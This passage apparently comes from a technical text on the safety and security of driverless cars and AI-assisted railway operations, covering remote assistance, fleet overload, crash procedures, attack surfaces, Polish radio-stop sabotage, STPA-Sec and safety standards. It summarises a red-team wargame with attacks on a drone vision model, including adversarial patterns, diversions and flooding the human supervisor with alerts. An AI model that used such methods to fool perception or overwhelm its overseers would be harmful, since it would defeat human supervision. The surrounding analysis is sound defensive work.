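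Waymo is the only one of the seven with agents overseas. They make up about half of its remote staff and hold Philippine driving licences rather than US ones. Waymo says it trains them on the road rules of the cities they serve, retests all agents every six months, and reserves complex emergencies for a US-based team. Markey's office says a foreign licence is no substitute for a US exam. Local knowledge matters for questions like the one in Austin, because the meaning of a bus's stop arm is a local rule, but the agent who got that question wrong was in Michigan. One error can't show whether US or overseas agents answer better, but Waymo could find out by giving both groups the same recordings.

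Aurora's specialists work 12-hour shifts, while May Mobility's work less than eight hours and take a ten-minute break after every 75 minutes. Agents who wait for requests are less affected by Bainbridge's vigilance problem because they don't have to notice the failure themselves, but they may still be slow or careless at the end of a long night shift.

Tesla gives its staff the most power. As a last resort, they may take direct control of a car that is stationary or barely moving and drive it at no more than 10 mph. Tesla says this lets them move a badly placed car without waiting for someone to reach it. That is useful when the car is on a railway crossing or in front of a fire station. But the staff member is then a remote driver, so transmission delay directly affects their driving. At 10 mph, a car travels 1.3 metres in 300 milliseconds. Tesla did not disclose its delay, though its software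 checks the quality of the connection before accepting commands. Waymo's tool for leaving a fast lane is much more limited, and by February 2026 the company had never used it outside training.

Markey's office reports that every company claimed its cars would ignore dangerous advice. Six of the letters say this in some form, but Tesla's says only that commands must stay within a "carefully validated safety envelope", with limits on speed and acceleration. The Austin case casts doubt on the claim, as the office argues, but the claim is more credible for some kinds of advice than for others.

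When an agent suggests a path, the car can check it for people and obstacles, as Waymo's car did with the cyclist. An accident would then require both the agent and the car to make a mistake. When an agent answers a question of fact, the car has much less to check the answer against, since it asked because its own evidence was unclear. The car in Austin could confirm that the road ahead was clear, but that didn't show whether the bus was loading children. For such questions, the agent's answer is close to a command, whatever the company calls it. The remote link therefore also deserves protection from anyone who might deliberately give false answers.

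### When every car asks at once

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to about 130,000 customers in San Francisco. Traffic lights went dark across much of the city, and Waymo cars stopped at junctions, where some blocked traffic. Waymo suspended its service.

Waymo explained a few days later that its cars treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, but sometimes ask a remote agent for confirmation first. It had introduced these requests as a precaution when its fleet was small. On the day of the outage, the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals. The outage caused a spike in requests, and the backlog delayed answers and added to the congestion.

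Asking for confirmation seems only to improve safety when engineers consider one car at one junction. A small calculation illustrates the effect across a whole fleet, using Waymo's later figures of about 70 agents and 3,000 cars and invented numbers for everything else.

Suppose that on a normal day each car needs one answer an hour and each answer takes an agent 30 seconds. The fleet then sends 50 requests a minute, which keeps 25 agents busy. The other 45 are free, so almost no car waits.

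Then the power fails in one city, where 600 of the cars are driving. The remaining 2,400 cars still need 20 agents, which leaves 50 for the affected city. Together those 50 can give 100 answers a minute. Each affected car drives for two minutes, reaches a dark signal and asks for confirmation.

When 600 cars share 100 answers a minute, each car gets one answer every six minutes. It drives for two of those minutes and stands at a junction for the other four. At any moment, about 400 of the city's 600 cars are therefore stationary, even though the staffing had seemed almost three times as large as necessary.

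| Change during the power cut | Time standing at each question |
|---|---|
| None | 4 minutes |
| Agents need a minute per answer because the scenes are confusing | 10 minutes |
| The company doubles its staff to 140 | About half a minute |
| Cars ask at only one dark signal in four | About half a minute |

Doubling the staff would solve the problem, but the company would be paying 70 people to wait for a rare event. Having the cars ask for help less often would also solve it, at almost no cost, provided they can handle most dark traffic signals by themselves. Waymo chose a version of this and said it would give its cars information about power cuts so that they could proceed more decisively. Waymo should check how this affects crashes, because the cars made those requests as a precaution.

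The calculation assumes that any agent can answer any request, which is optimistic because Waymo's agents may answer only the types for which they have passed a test. It also omits the chance that a car resolves its own question while waiting, a pessimistic omission because some cars would do so.

A company can also reduce the number of cars in service. Zoox monitors how busy its remote staff are and, if necessary, makes fewer taxis available or moves requests to another centre. Such a rule works in a power cut only if it takes effect before the queue of requests builds up, because a car already stuck at a junction cannot return to its depot.

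The fallback for an unanswered question needs the same attention. Interiano explains that if no specialist responds, an Aurora truck should remain safe by performing a manoeuvre such as pulling off the freeway. This is sensible for a single truck, but hundreds of taxis stopping at once can block ambulances and fire engines, even if each stop is safe on its own. Analysing one vehicle or testing one agent would not reveal this hazard.

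The departure check would have a similar weakness if remote staff had to clear every "no result". One person could handle the few dirty lenses of an ordinary day, but on the first snowy morning of winter, every platform camera on the line might produce a "no result" within the same ten minutes. The railway would need a rule for that morning, such as sending attendants to the busiest stations the night before.

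### What to do after a crash

Another San Francisco case shows how a procedure can cause harm when a car follows it automatically. On the evening of 2 October 2023, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, which was owned mainly by General Motors. The taxi braked but still hit her, then stopped. It then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres), at up to about 7 mph. She survived with serious injuries.

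Cruise explained in a recall filing the next month that the software had wrongly classified the crash as a side impact. The software was programmed to move the car out of traffic after such a crash. This is the right response to most minor collisions, and human drivers learn it too. But a human driver would know that a person had just gone under the car, and would stay put or get out and look.

The software could pull the car over without anyone's permission. Cruise's remedy changed the software in 950 cars so that they would stay still after a crash like this one. In the earlier analysis's terms, the requirement is that a car must not move after a collision until something has established that nobody is underneath or touching it. This rule protects the pedestrian even when the crash classifier is wrong, while a better classifier would only make the old rule fail less often.

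Waiting can also be dangerous, especially on a fast road, where other vehicles may hit the stationary car. Waymo states in its letter that its cars are designed to pull over after detecting a collision "with or without" confirmation from a person. It doesn't explain which collisions are exceptions.

In January 2026, one of its cars did stay where it was after hitting a child near a school in Santa Monica, California. According to the NTSB, the car was travelling at 17 mph before it braked, and it stopped in its lane almost immediately after the impact. The child fell, then walked to the kerb with minor injuries. A remote agent called 911 and only later directed the car to the side of the road. This order is safer than Cruise's, but the agent's decision was also easier because the child had already walked away.

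Operating procedures also include what a company's staff tell the authorities. Cruise employees met regulators the day after the crash. California's motor vehicle department later said that the video it saw had ended when the car first stopped, before the dragging. Cruise said it had played the whole recording. A law firm that Cruise hired to investigate concluded that connection problems had probably kept officials from seeing all of it clearly, and that staff who knew about the dragging had relied on the video to show it instead of telling officials about it. The department suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, and Cruise later admitted filing a false report with NHTSA that left out the dragging.

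A written procedure could have required someone to state, in the first call, every movement the car made after the impact. Regulators would then have known within a day that the other Cruise cars on the road might respond to a crash the same way.

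## How operators create an attack surface

In Austin, a remote agent's answer sent a driverless car past a school bus that was loading children. The agent apparently made a mistake, but the car would have done the same if someone had tricked or bribed the agent into answering "No", or had logged in as the agent and given that answer. An operation's attack surface, all the points where an adversary can influence it, therefore includes every person whose input can start, stop or redirect a vehicle.

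A vulnerability is a weakness that an adversary could exploit at one of those points, and a threat is an adversary with the means and a motive to do so. In the departure check, the driver's view of the platform is part of the attack surface because the driver acts on it. If the driver would start the train when anyone waves a hand, the railway has a vulnerability. The threat could be a saboteur, a thief or a bored teenager. A railway can seldom control who wants to interfere with its trains, but it can require a signal that is harder to fake.

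### Four ways to reach the same wrong command

Suppose a driver receives permission to depart while a child is in the gap. This could have come about in four ways.

| Case | What happened | What the log shows |
|---|---|---|
| Error | The attendant overlooked the child | A genuine permission |
| Deception | Someone tampered with the screen, or phoned the attendant with a false all-clear | A genuine permission based on false information |
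| Impersonation | Someone else sent the permission in the attendant's place | A permission that the attendant never gave |
| Intent | The attendant saw the child and gave permission anyway | A genuine permission |

An attendant who acts under threat belongs in the last row, because they also know the command is wrong. A mistaken command and a deliberately wrong one produce identical log entries, so a railway can't rely on its records to identify a dishonest employee.

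The remedies also differ. Practice and a clearer screen reduce ordinary errors. Authentication, which checks that a command comes from the person it appears to come from, stops an impostor. It doesn't help when an attendant has been deceived, because the attendant's permission is genuine. Limiting what a single permission can do reduces the harm in all four cases.

### An adversary chooses the moment

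An earlier calculation put the chance of a dangerous departure at one in a million by multiplying the chances that a person is in the gap (one in 1,000), that the model misses them and that staff overlook them. The result is small because these events rarely coincide by chance. But a factor no longer reduces the result if an adversary can arrange the event or wait for it. If an adversary waited until the camera was out of order and then distracted the attendant, the chance of a dangerous departure would rise to one in 1,000.

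Averages also hide the moments when staff are most vulnerable. The UK government's *Annual Report for 2024* on rail accidents describes staff who found it hard to switch quickly from a quiet spell to a demanding task such as dispatching a train. An adversary can watch for such a moment, even though these moments may barely affect a yearly error rate.

Statistics are still useful for frequent, petty abuse. Poland's rail regulator recorded between 482 and 709 unauthorised emergency stop signals each year from 2018 to 2022, according to ZBS's *Radio-Stop nie wiadomo skąd* (2023), an article in a Polish rail magazine. A train company could therefore plan for one or two a day, but it could not have used those counts to predict the wave of signals in late August 2023.

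A railway can also stage a particular deception and measure how often it works. If 300 staged attempts all failed, the 3/n rule would support a success rate of at most 1%. That limit would apply only to the deception tested, and a real adversary would try another. It is more useful to ask what is the worst the wrong command could do, and whether anyone would notice in time.

### Who can make the system do what

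Analysts can find the people in an attack surface by listing what each person can make the system do, what that person relies on to decide, and who could tamper with it. The list for the departure check might look like this.

| Role | Can make the system | Relies on | Who could tamper with that |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attendant | Hold or release one train | The alert screen, a view of the platform, calls from colleagues | Someone with access to the screen's data; a caller posing as a colleague |
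| Driver | Start or stop one train | The permission, the door light, the radio | Someone posing as the attendant or a controller |
| Control-centre staff | Stop many trains; approve overrides | Calls from staff, signalling displays | A false caller; someone with access to the displays |
| Maintenance contractor | Move or switch off a camera; bypass an interlock for a test | Work orders | Someone who can issue or forge a work order |
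| Model supplier | Change the model at every station | Test results, labelled images | A dishonest employee; a company that supplies the images |

A remote assistance centre for driverless cars has a similar list.

| Role | Can make the system | Relies on | Who could tamper with that |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote agent | Send a stationary car forward or along a new path | Camera images and the wording of the question | Someone who alters the images or stages the scene |
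| Shift manager | Withdraw cars from service; change the rules for agents | The length of the queue, calls from the authorities | A caller posing as the police |
| Account administrator | Give someone an agent's powers | Requests from managers | Someone posing as a manager |
| Depot contractor | Clean, adjust or disconnect sensors | Work orders | Someone who can issue or forge a work order |
| Police officer or road worker | Stop or redirect a car with a gesture | A view of the road | Not needed: an impostor can make the gesture |

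The people who can affect the most of a system often work far from the vehicle. A contractor who turns a camera the wrong way affects one platform, while a supplier's engineer can affect every station overnight. NIK's *Funkcjonowanie systemów zarządzania kryzysowego na kolei* (2024), a report by Poland's state audit office, describes one such case from March 2022. A supplier loaded a software update into control centres of PKP PLK, the company that runs most of the country's tracks, and the update made the computers encode dates wrongly. Signalling broke down in 13 of the company's 23 regional divisions, and the disruption led to 457 cancelled trains. It was an accident and involved no AI, but an adversary inside the supplier could have reached just as many control centres.

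A supplier may also have interests of its own. In *Crisis Management System on Rail Networks in Poland*, Zubrzycka-Wasil, who works at the audit office, describes trains that would not run after a competitor of their manufacturer serviced them. The competitor hired hackers to examine the software, and their findings suggested that the manufacturer might have programmed the trains to fail under certain conditions, such as after spending more than ten days at the coordinates of a competitor's workshop. The audit office has not investigated the case, so this remains a suspicion. The case did not involve AI either.

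It is difficult to exclude outsiders from the people who can influence a system. A driverless car has to obey a police officer's hand signals, and a train driver should brake for a stranger who waves from the track. In late 2024, a Polish lorry driver whose vehicle was stuck on a level crossing ran about waving at an oncoming train, according to the State Commission on Railway Accident Investigation's *Annual Report 2024*. A train driver could not check a stranger's identity in that time, and people would die if drivers had to ignore strangers.

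An adversary can also overload people without deceiving anyone, for example by causing a backlog of requests like the one during the San Francisco power cut. A company can prepare for both accidental and deliberate backlogs by testing what its cars do when nobody answers.

Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, told a US Senate hearing in February 2026 that "You cannot actually hack into it, connect to it, and drive it remotely." SecureWorld's *Waymo Robotaxi 'Guidance' Operators Raise Security, Safety Concerns* (2026) objects that this leaves open whether someone could tamper with the guidance that agents give. The objection is sound, because a wrong "No" was enough to let the car in Austin pass the bus. But SecureWorld gives no example of an attack through remote staff, so its concern is based on how the cars work, not on past incidents. Markey (2026), the senator who questioned seven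 companies about remote assistance, fears that hostile actors could physically take over a centre abroad. That might be easier than taking over one in Michigan, but the damage in either place would depend on what the agents' accounts can make a car do.

### Emergency stops in Poland

Late on Friday 25 August 2023, someone began sending emergency stop signals to trains near Szczecin, in north-western Poland. Between the signals, the Russian national anthem and part of a speech by Vladimir Putin reportedly played over railway radios. The signals delayed more than 20 services overnight, according to Notes from Poland's *Policeman among those arrested over disruption of Poland's train system* (2023). On Sunday, three more signals stopped trains in the north-east. Police arrested two men in Białystok that day, one of them a serving police officer, but on Tuesday unauthorised signals stopped 25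 trains in four regions, according to Reuters' *Poland investigates further cases of railway disruptions*.

In these incidents, the attackers impersonated railway staff raising an alarm. The system, called radio-stop, used an unencrypted signal, and trains braked without any check on who had sent it. The incidents involved no AI, and nobody had to break into a computer.

A deputy interior minister suspected that the signals were an attempt to destabilise the country before an election, while the security website Niebezpiecznik thought they were probably pranks. ZBS quotes a security official who said there was too little information to attribute them to Russia. Whatever the motive, trains that checked who had sent a stop signal would have been protected.

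Poland had a good reason for making the signal easy to send. ZBS recounts that in August 1980, near Otłoczyn, a freight train set off without permission towards an oncoming passenger train. The signallers knew the trains would collide but had no way to stop either one, and 67 people died. The railway decided to introduce radio-stop after that collision. ZBS also cites an earlier audit, which found that the signal prevented 58 accidents between the start of 2012 and mid-2017. Over the same period, PKP PLK recorded 1,873 unauthorised uses, or about 32 for each accident prevented. The trade-off still seems worthwhile if even one of those 58 accidents would have been as deadly as the one near Otłoczyn.

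The bargain has since become worse. The table uses figures from the State Commission on Railway Accident Investigation.

| Stop signals sent by | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| People outside the railway | 676 | 806 |
| Railway staff, without good reason | 110 | 164 |
| Railway staff, to prevent an accident | 70 | 63 |
| Total | 856 | 1,033 |

By 2024, only about one Radio Stop signal in 16 was justified. In Radio Kraków's *Wymiana urządzeń Radio Stop zajmie Polskim Liniom Kolejowym jeszcze rok*, Ireneusz Merchel, then president of PKP PLK, says the signaller and the driver contact each other at once to find out whether the alarm is genuine, and if it isn't, the train moves again within minutes. The railway relies on these two people to catch false signals, but they hear so many that they may come to expect them. If they release a train too hastily after a genuine alarm, they could send it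 towards the danger.

Merchel also says that false signals cause delays but no danger. Poland's Internal Security Agency (ABW) disagrees. In April 2025, officers in Wrocław caught a 57-year-old man who had been stopping trains on the city's bridges for more than a year. ABW's *Mężczyzna, który zatrzymywał pociągi systemem radio-stop, ujęty na gorącym uczynku* states that he created a risk of a large-scale disaster. PKP PLK has a reason to play down the danger, and ABW has a reason to stress it. A single stop on open track probably causes little more than a delay, but passengers sometimes climb out of a stranded train, which is dangerous on a bridge.

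### STPA-Sec

STPA-Sec extends STPA to deliberate harm. The first three steps stay the same, but in the fourth, analysts also ask how an adversary could cause each unsafe control action. They don't have to start from a list of possible attackers, which would never be complete. The control structure can also include the people who use an AI system's advice. For example, *Hazard Analysis of Military AI Systems Using STPA-Sec* (Harguess, 2025) considers the danger that an AI's output bypasses the checks meant to validate it.

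*Operationalizing Wargaming for STPA-SEC of AI-Enabled Systems* (Walsh, Schulker and Cunningham, 2026) describes how researchers at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute tried the method in an exercise about drones guarding a military base. A computer vision model looks for people, other software directs the drones, and one person supervises them all. A defending team used STPA-Sec to predict attacks and choose protections. An attacking team with incomplete knowledge of the system used a modified version to plan attacks.

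In one unsafe control action, a drone gives no alert when an unidentified person is present. The researchers describe three attacks that could cause this.

| Attack | Protection | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Intruders disguise themselves as friendly troops | Friendly troops carry machine-readable tags | Fails |
| Intruders wear a pattern that makes the vision model miss them | Training the model on such patterns, or filtering the images | Needs a practical test |
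| Something ambiguous elsewhere draws the drone away | None | Succeeds |

A component test of the vision model might reveal its weakness to patterns, but not the diversion, in which the model works properly and the drone investigates something unclear, as its designers intended. The departure check has a similar weakness, because an attendant who goes to help with a disturbance at one end of the platform can't watch the doors at the other.

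The attacking team devised 21 attacks, including a plan to overwhelm the human supervisor with alerts from many drones. The defenders had not anticipated 11 of the attacks, and 10 succeeded at least in part. Both teams listed the same four losses, but the defenders ranked injuries first and the loss of sensitive information last, while the attackers ranked the loss of information first. Although the attackers lacked complete knowledge of the system, they also worked out five responsibilities it would need, and all five were in the real design. Keeping a design secret may therefore protect a system less than its owners hope.

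Walsh and colleagues conclude that STPA-Sec helps defenders anticipate attacks, but the defenders in their exercise missed more than half of them, and no team used a different method for comparison. The exercise supports having a second team attack the design more than it supports STPA-Sec itself. The outcomes also need testing in practice. For instance, the disguise might succeed if intruders could copy or steal a tag.

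STPA-Sec can also overlook security problems that don't affect safety, as *Data-flow-based adaption of the System-Theoretic Process Analysis for Security (STPA-Sec)* points out. For example, someone who stole the platform camera's recordings would harm passengers' privacy without causing a train to move. Analysts can cover such harms by listing them as losses from the start, as both teams in the drone exercise did with sensitive information.

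### The departure permission under attack

The earlier analysis of the departure check used four classes of scenario to examine the unsafe control action "the attendant gives departure permission while a person is in the gap". STPA-Sec adds to each class the scenarios that someone causes deliberately.

| Class | By accident | On purpose | Requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controller | False alarms teach the attendant to dismiss alerts | Someone causes false alarms until the attendant dismisses them | Staff investigate any cluster of false alarms |
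| Feedback | The screen shows the previous train's result | Someone feeds the screen a false "clear" | The screen accepts only recent results that provably come from that platform's camera |
| Control path | The driver mistakes a wave for permission | An impostor signals to the driver | Drivers start only on an authenticated electronic permission |
| Controlled process | The driver starts the train out of habit | Someone has disabled the interlock, and the driver starts without permission | Two people must approve every interlock bypass, and the control centre can see it |

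Walsh and colleagues argue that accidents and attacks arise from the same design flaws, so one remedy may prevent both. For example, a driver who ignores all gestures will neither mistake a wave for permission nor be fooled by an impostor. But the earlier requirement that the screen remove "clear" after one second without a new result protects only against a frozen camera, not against someone who sends a false "clear" every second.

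Engineers face the same problem with messages between machines. To catch accidental damage, they add a checksum, a number calculated from the message's contents. If interference changes the message, the checksum almost certainly no longer matches. But an adversary who changes the message can calculate a new checksum. A message authentication code prevents this because calculating it requires a secret key. A railway that has done a safety analysis therefore still has to check which of its protections work only if nobody is trying to defeat them.

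An authenticated image can still mislead, because the message authentication code shows that the image came from the right camera, but not that the camera could see the whole gap. The railway needs another view of the gap to check that.

### Would removing people help?

Adversaries can exploit people. They can bribe a railway attendant or lie to one over the phone, and neither tactic works on software. The argument that a railway could shrink its attack surface by removing the attendant starts from this true premise, but it also needs three others, which are weaker.

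The attendant's authority remains after the attendant is removed, because something else must then decide when the train may leave. If software decides, the authority passes to whoever can change the software or the data it uses. If remote staff handle the cases in which the camera gives no result, the authority passes to them, and they may see the platform only through the same camera.

The argument also assumes that the replacement is harder to attack. Even if it is, and the attack surface has fewer points, one successful attack may affect far more trains. Suppose a railway replaces the attendants on 100 platforms with one central program, and attacking the program takes 20 times as much effort as deceiving one attendant. Disrupting a single train now takes 20 times the effort, but disrupting trains at all 100 platforms takes only a fifth as much as before, because an adversary can reach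 every platform through the program instead of deceiving 100 attendants.

People also detect attacks, which contradicts the last premise, that the person added only risk. A signaller and a driver can work out that a stop signal was false, and an attendant may notice that the screen shows "clear" while someone is standing in the gap. Drivers can also notice damaged track, and stopping before it protects passengers whether or not the damage was deliberate. In November 2025, saboteurs damaged the line between Warsaw and Lublin, and two trains had to stop, according to the Polish government's *Act of sabotage on the railway* (2025). On 13 January 2026, a driver on another Polish line decided to stop a train before a cracked rail. ZZM (2026), the train drivers' union, reports that the railway had already received information about possible damage but had neither imposed a speed limit nor halted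 traffic. The union has an interest in showing that drivers are needed, and it doesn't attribute the crack to sabotage.

Automation can detect some attacks that people would miss, such as a permission sent from an unknown device. But it detects only what its designers specified or what resembles its training data. A railway that removes its attendants should therefore list what they notice as well as what they do, and decide who or what will detect those things afterwards.

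The argument does hold for authority that nobody needs. If contractors can change the model's alert threshold from a laptop but never need to, the railway can remove that power and lose nothing. A door interlock that no one can adjust remotely also gives an adversary fewer options than a person who decides whether the doors are closed. It is usually better to start with these unnecessary powers than with the staff.

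### Defences and their costs

Limiting authority is the most general defence. If the attendant's permission applies to one train for five seconds, a deceived or dishonest attendant can endanger only that train. Waymo's tool for moving a stopped car out of a fast lane works at 2 mph, which limits what an impostor could do with it. These limits also reduce what staff can do in an emergency. Tesla's remote staff have more power to move a badly placed car, but someone who stole their access would gain the same power.

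Engineers can write the limits as formal rules about who may give which command, then check by computer that the rules don't contradict the operation's goals. *A STORM-AI Primer with an Operationally Representative Example* (2026) combines STPA-Sec with this kind of access-control logic for systems that may include AI. Engineers can use the logic to show that only an attendant's account may release a train, but not to check whether the attendant is telling the truth.

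Authentication would have prevented most of the Polish stops, but it is expensive and slow to introduce. In Radio Kraków's *PKP PLK nieuzasadnione użycie sygnałów radio stop nie generuje zagrożeń dla ludzi*, Merchel says replacing analogue radio equipment with digital would cost about 200 million zlotys, most of which the train companies would pay. At the time of Merchel's other interview, the companies still had to replace 42% of their devices. According to NIK (2024), one of them, Koleje Śląskie, had listed unauthorised stop signals in its hazard registers for 2020–2023, but it could not change the shared radio network alone.

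By early 2026, PKP PLK was introducing a digital radio system, GSM-R, on about 1,500 km of line. PKP PLK's *Nowe odcinki z cyfrową łącznością kolejową. GSM‑R obejmuje kolejne linie w Polsce* (2026) states that the system protects calls from interference and greatly reduces the risk of unauthorised alarms. Digital radio is also vulnerable, because many trains may depend on the same network. On 23 June 2026, a failure of Germany's digital rail communications stopped trains throughout the country for about two hours, according to Rzeczpospolita's *Tajemnicza awaria w Niemczech. Przestały jeździć pociągi* (2026). A railway that requires authentication therefore needs a rule for when the authentication system fails. If the rule is to accept any voice on an old radio, an adversary has a reason to cause the failure.

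An independent check makes an adversary deceive two people or devices instead of one. But a single attack may defeat two checks that would rarely fail together by accident. Two cameras from different production batches are unlikely to break on the same evening, yet one false update from their supplier could blind both. Altered images could likewise deceive two remote agents who both see them. A pressure sensor in the platform edge, made by another company and connected by its own cable, would improve the departure check more than a second camera or remote agent. The railway would have to buy and maintain the sensor, and attendants would spend time whenever its readings conflicted with the camera's.

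Railways can also make it easier to stop a train than to release one. Anyone on the platform might be able to hold the train, while only an authenticated attendant who has just checked the gap can let it go. An impostor could then delay a train but not dispatch it. This is not always safe, since a train on fire in a tunnel needs to keep moving. It also doesn't prevent attacks whose purpose is to stop the train, as in Poland, where thieves have used radio-stop to halt freight trains and steal fuel or gravel.

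A radio that can order an emergency stop should prove its identity automatically, so that the signaller only has to press a button. Requiring a password before every stop would be worse, because a signaller who sees two trains approaching each other may have only seconds. In Poland, members of the public can report danger by phone but can't brake a train themselves. Signs at level crossings give an identification number and an emergency phone number. In 2024, PKP PLK recorded 8,560 potential hazards through this system, according to the State Commission on Railway Accident Investigation. The calls led to speed limits in 764 cases and stopped traffic in 402. A false caller may still get a train stopped, but first has to convince someone who can ask questions and check with other staff.

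A railway can also limit how much of the line each emergency stop affects. At the departure check, a passenger's emergency button could hold the train at that platform without affecting the rest of the line. The attendant would look along the doors, clear the hold and, if anyone saw who pressed the button, record who it was. Someone who pressed it every evening would delay only one train at a time. The railway would still have to monitor how attendants responded, because after many false alarms they might clear a hold without looking.

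## Safety cases, standards and legal responsibility

For the departure check, the supplier would have test results for the model, the railway would have results from trials with its attendants, and the train builder would have data on the interlock. A safety case combines such evidence into a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Standards set out what the argument should cover, and the law determines who has to make it.

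### A safety case for the departure check

The argument starts with a top claim, such as "at this station, at most 10 trains in a million start with a person in the gap". Engineers divide it into smaller claims until each is narrow enough to support with evidence. They also have to cover the opposite hazard, a train that cannot leave a burning platform because smoke has blinded the camera. With invented figures, the case might contain these claims:

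| Part | Claim | Evidence | Assumption about someone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Misses at most 1 in 100 adults, small children, and hands or feet | 300 independent test encounters for each group, without a miss | The railway keeps light, crowding and camera position within the tested limits |
| Attendant | Overlooks at most 40% of the people the model misses | 100 trials with dummies, of which attendants missed 30 | The supplier does not change the alert threshold without telling the railway |
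| Driver | Starts only on a valid electronic permission | Recorded departures | Platform staff never wave a train off |
| Interlock | Cuts power unless the permission is less than five seconds old | Fault tests and development records | The train company inspects it every 2,000 hours |
| Rule book | Lets staff release a train within 30 seconds in a fire | Staged exercises | The control centre answers the radio at once |

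Each assumption in the last column creates a duty for another party. Railway engineers call these safety-related application conditions, and the safety case is incomplete if nobody has accepted one of them. If the supplier assumes that crowds stay within the tested limits, someone at the railway has to watch the crowd and know what to do when it grows too large.

The component test supplies one number in the argument, and the railway has to supply the others. Suppose observers saw someone in the gap at 10 of 10,000 departures. The best estimate is one in 1,000, but a cautious upper limit is about 1.7 in 1,000. With the limits for the model and the attendant, the chance that a train starts because both missed someone is:

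0.0017 × 0.01 × 0.4 ≈ 7 in a million departures.

That leaves three in a million for dismissed alerts, passengers who reach in after the last image, and every other cause. If the railway had used its best estimates instead, this branch would have come to three in a million, and the safety case would have appeared to have a much larger margin.

The multiplication applies only to accidents, because an adversary can choose when to attack. The safety case needs separate claims about deliberate interference, for example that nobody can send a permission from an unregistered device, supported by evidence from a team that tried to do it.

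A company usually writes its own safety case, so it has an incentive to collect favourable evidence. Thomas and Conrad recommend building the case alongside the design and stating how uncertain each argument is, so that developers can still change the design if an argument is weak. Even a very long safety case may be incomplete. Zeller and Schnitzer (2025), in *Assuring Safety of AI-based Systems*, point to a published case for a pedestrian detector whose argument is huge even though the operating domain is very restricted, and it is still unclear whether that argument is complete.

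### What the main standards assess

EN 50126 (current edition 2017), the European standard for railway reliability and safety, covers a system's life from first concept to disposal. It includes human error as an influence on safety but leaves security to other documents. Software falls under EN 50716 (2023), which discusses AI but doesn't explain how to approve it.

The EU's common safety method is a regulation, not a standard. It applies when a railway makes a significant technical, operational or organisational change, so both installing a camera and withdrawing attendants can qualify. The company proposing the change assesses the risk, and an independent body checks the assessment.

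Road vehicle standards divide hazards by cause. ISO 26262 (2018) covers hazards caused by malfunctions in a vehicle's electronics, such as a broken camera cable. ISO 21448 (2022) covers hazards that arise without a malfunction, such as when a detector works as built but cannot recognise a pedestrian in fog. It also covers foreseeable misuse, as Patel and colleagues note.

ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) adds guidance on AI components, from choosing data to testing the trained model. Zeller and Schnitzer observe that it describes how to build an assurance argument but does not specify the safety requirements the AI must meet. A supplier could therefore follow the process and still deliver a component whose miss rate is too high for its intended use. UL 4600 (third edition, 2023) requires a safety case for a whole autonomous product, including its maintenance and its effects on other road users, but it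 also does not set a maximum acceptable crash rate.

| Document | People and procedures | Attacks | Where it hands over |
|---|---|---|---|
| EN 50126 | Covered as influences on safety | Outside its scope | EN 50716 for software; CLC/TS 50701 for security |
| Common safety method | Covered, including changes to staffing and rules | No method of its own | Codes of practice, which can include EN 50126 |
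| ISO 26262 | Mainly whether a driver can control the vehicle after a fault | Only coordination with security work | ISO 21448 when nothing is broken; ISO/SAE 21434 for security |
| ISO 21448 | Foreseeable misuse | Outside its scope | ISO 26262 for faults; ISO/SAE 21434 for security |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | Mainly the people who develop the AI | Mostly left to security standards | ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 for the vehicle |
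| UL 4600 | Covered, except for a driver who supervises the automation | Requires a security plan | Specialised standards for the details |

These boundaries cause trouble when a remote agent gives a wrong answer, as in Austin. ISO 26262 offers little help because nothing malfunctioned. An analyst could treat the mistake as misuse under ISO 21448, but that standard concentrates on the vehicle and its users, not on a distant office. UL 4600 fits best. If an impostor had sent the same answer, a security team would have handled it under a different standard. A company can avoid this split by giving its safety and security teams the same list of unsafe control actions.

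### From machine-learning evidence to railway approval

Rail engineers have no accepted way to show that a learned component is good enough. *Milestone Determination for Autonomous Railway Operation* (Josh H, John McD and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier work which found that the European rail standards give no concrete pathway for approving such a component.

The common safety method offers three ways to accept a risk: following a code of practice, comparing the system with a similar reference system, or estimating the risk explicitly. Thomas and Conrad find that explicit estimation is mostly the only option for machine learning, because no code of practice exists for it and driverless metros can serve as a reference for only some of the objectives. Published estimates for selected driving functions range from safety integrity level (SIL) 1 to, in exceptional cases, SIL 3.

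Some in the industry would use a human driver as the reference system. The perception system's target is comparatively strict if engineers assume that a driver makes one error in 1,000 hours, but much more lenient if they start from research on how few collisions drivers can avoid. Thomas and Conrad think a lower target would need good data and acceptance by both the authorities and the public. The public may be harder to persuade, since people may not accept a machine hitting someone even if a human driver would have hit them too.

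The safe.trAIn project tried to build the link from the other end, starting with what can go wrong in machine learning. Zeller and Schnitzer, who work at Siemens, describe the procedure:

1. List the AI safety concerns that apply to a driverless regional train, such as inaccurate labels or a lack of robustness.
2. Break each concern into goals for the particular use. Robustness on an open railway includes fog and heavy rain, which hardly matter inside a factory.
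3. Turn each goal into a requirement that someone can verify, with a threshold where possible.
4. Assign a test, measurement or review to a phase of development.
5. Enter the results in the safety case and submit it for independent assessment.

Zeller and Schnitzer consider existing methods or careful documentation sufficient for 17 of the 22 concerns on the project's list, but the project could not demonstrate that it had dealt with another four. It had no adequate way to show that results from synthetic images carry over to real ones. It also lacked methods for finding rare, difficult cases and recognising them in service. It did not address the model's uncertainty, and it had not applied available methods for detecting when conditions drift from the training data.

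They set aside the last concern, that the things to be detected might change, because humans will not evolve during a train's lifetime. This reasoning seems too quick. People will keep their shape, but a train may run for 30 years, and what people ride, push and leave on the track can change considerably in that time.

A larger difficulty is linking the verified requirements to the top claim. Zeller and Schnitzer acknowledge that engineers may be unable to determine how a given concern affects the whole system's safety, so a team of experts must judge where to set the threshold. Two competent teams could choose different thresholds for robustness, and neither could say how many accidents a year the difference would mean. Salay and colleagues found the same gap in road safety arguments, although Zeller and Schnitzer's argument has many more pieces of evidence.

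The list also barely covers staff. Its closest entry concerns transparency to stakeholders, which the project would address with documentation and an end-user manual. That may be reasonable for an unattended train, but a manual would not show whether attendants still look along the platform during the departure check.

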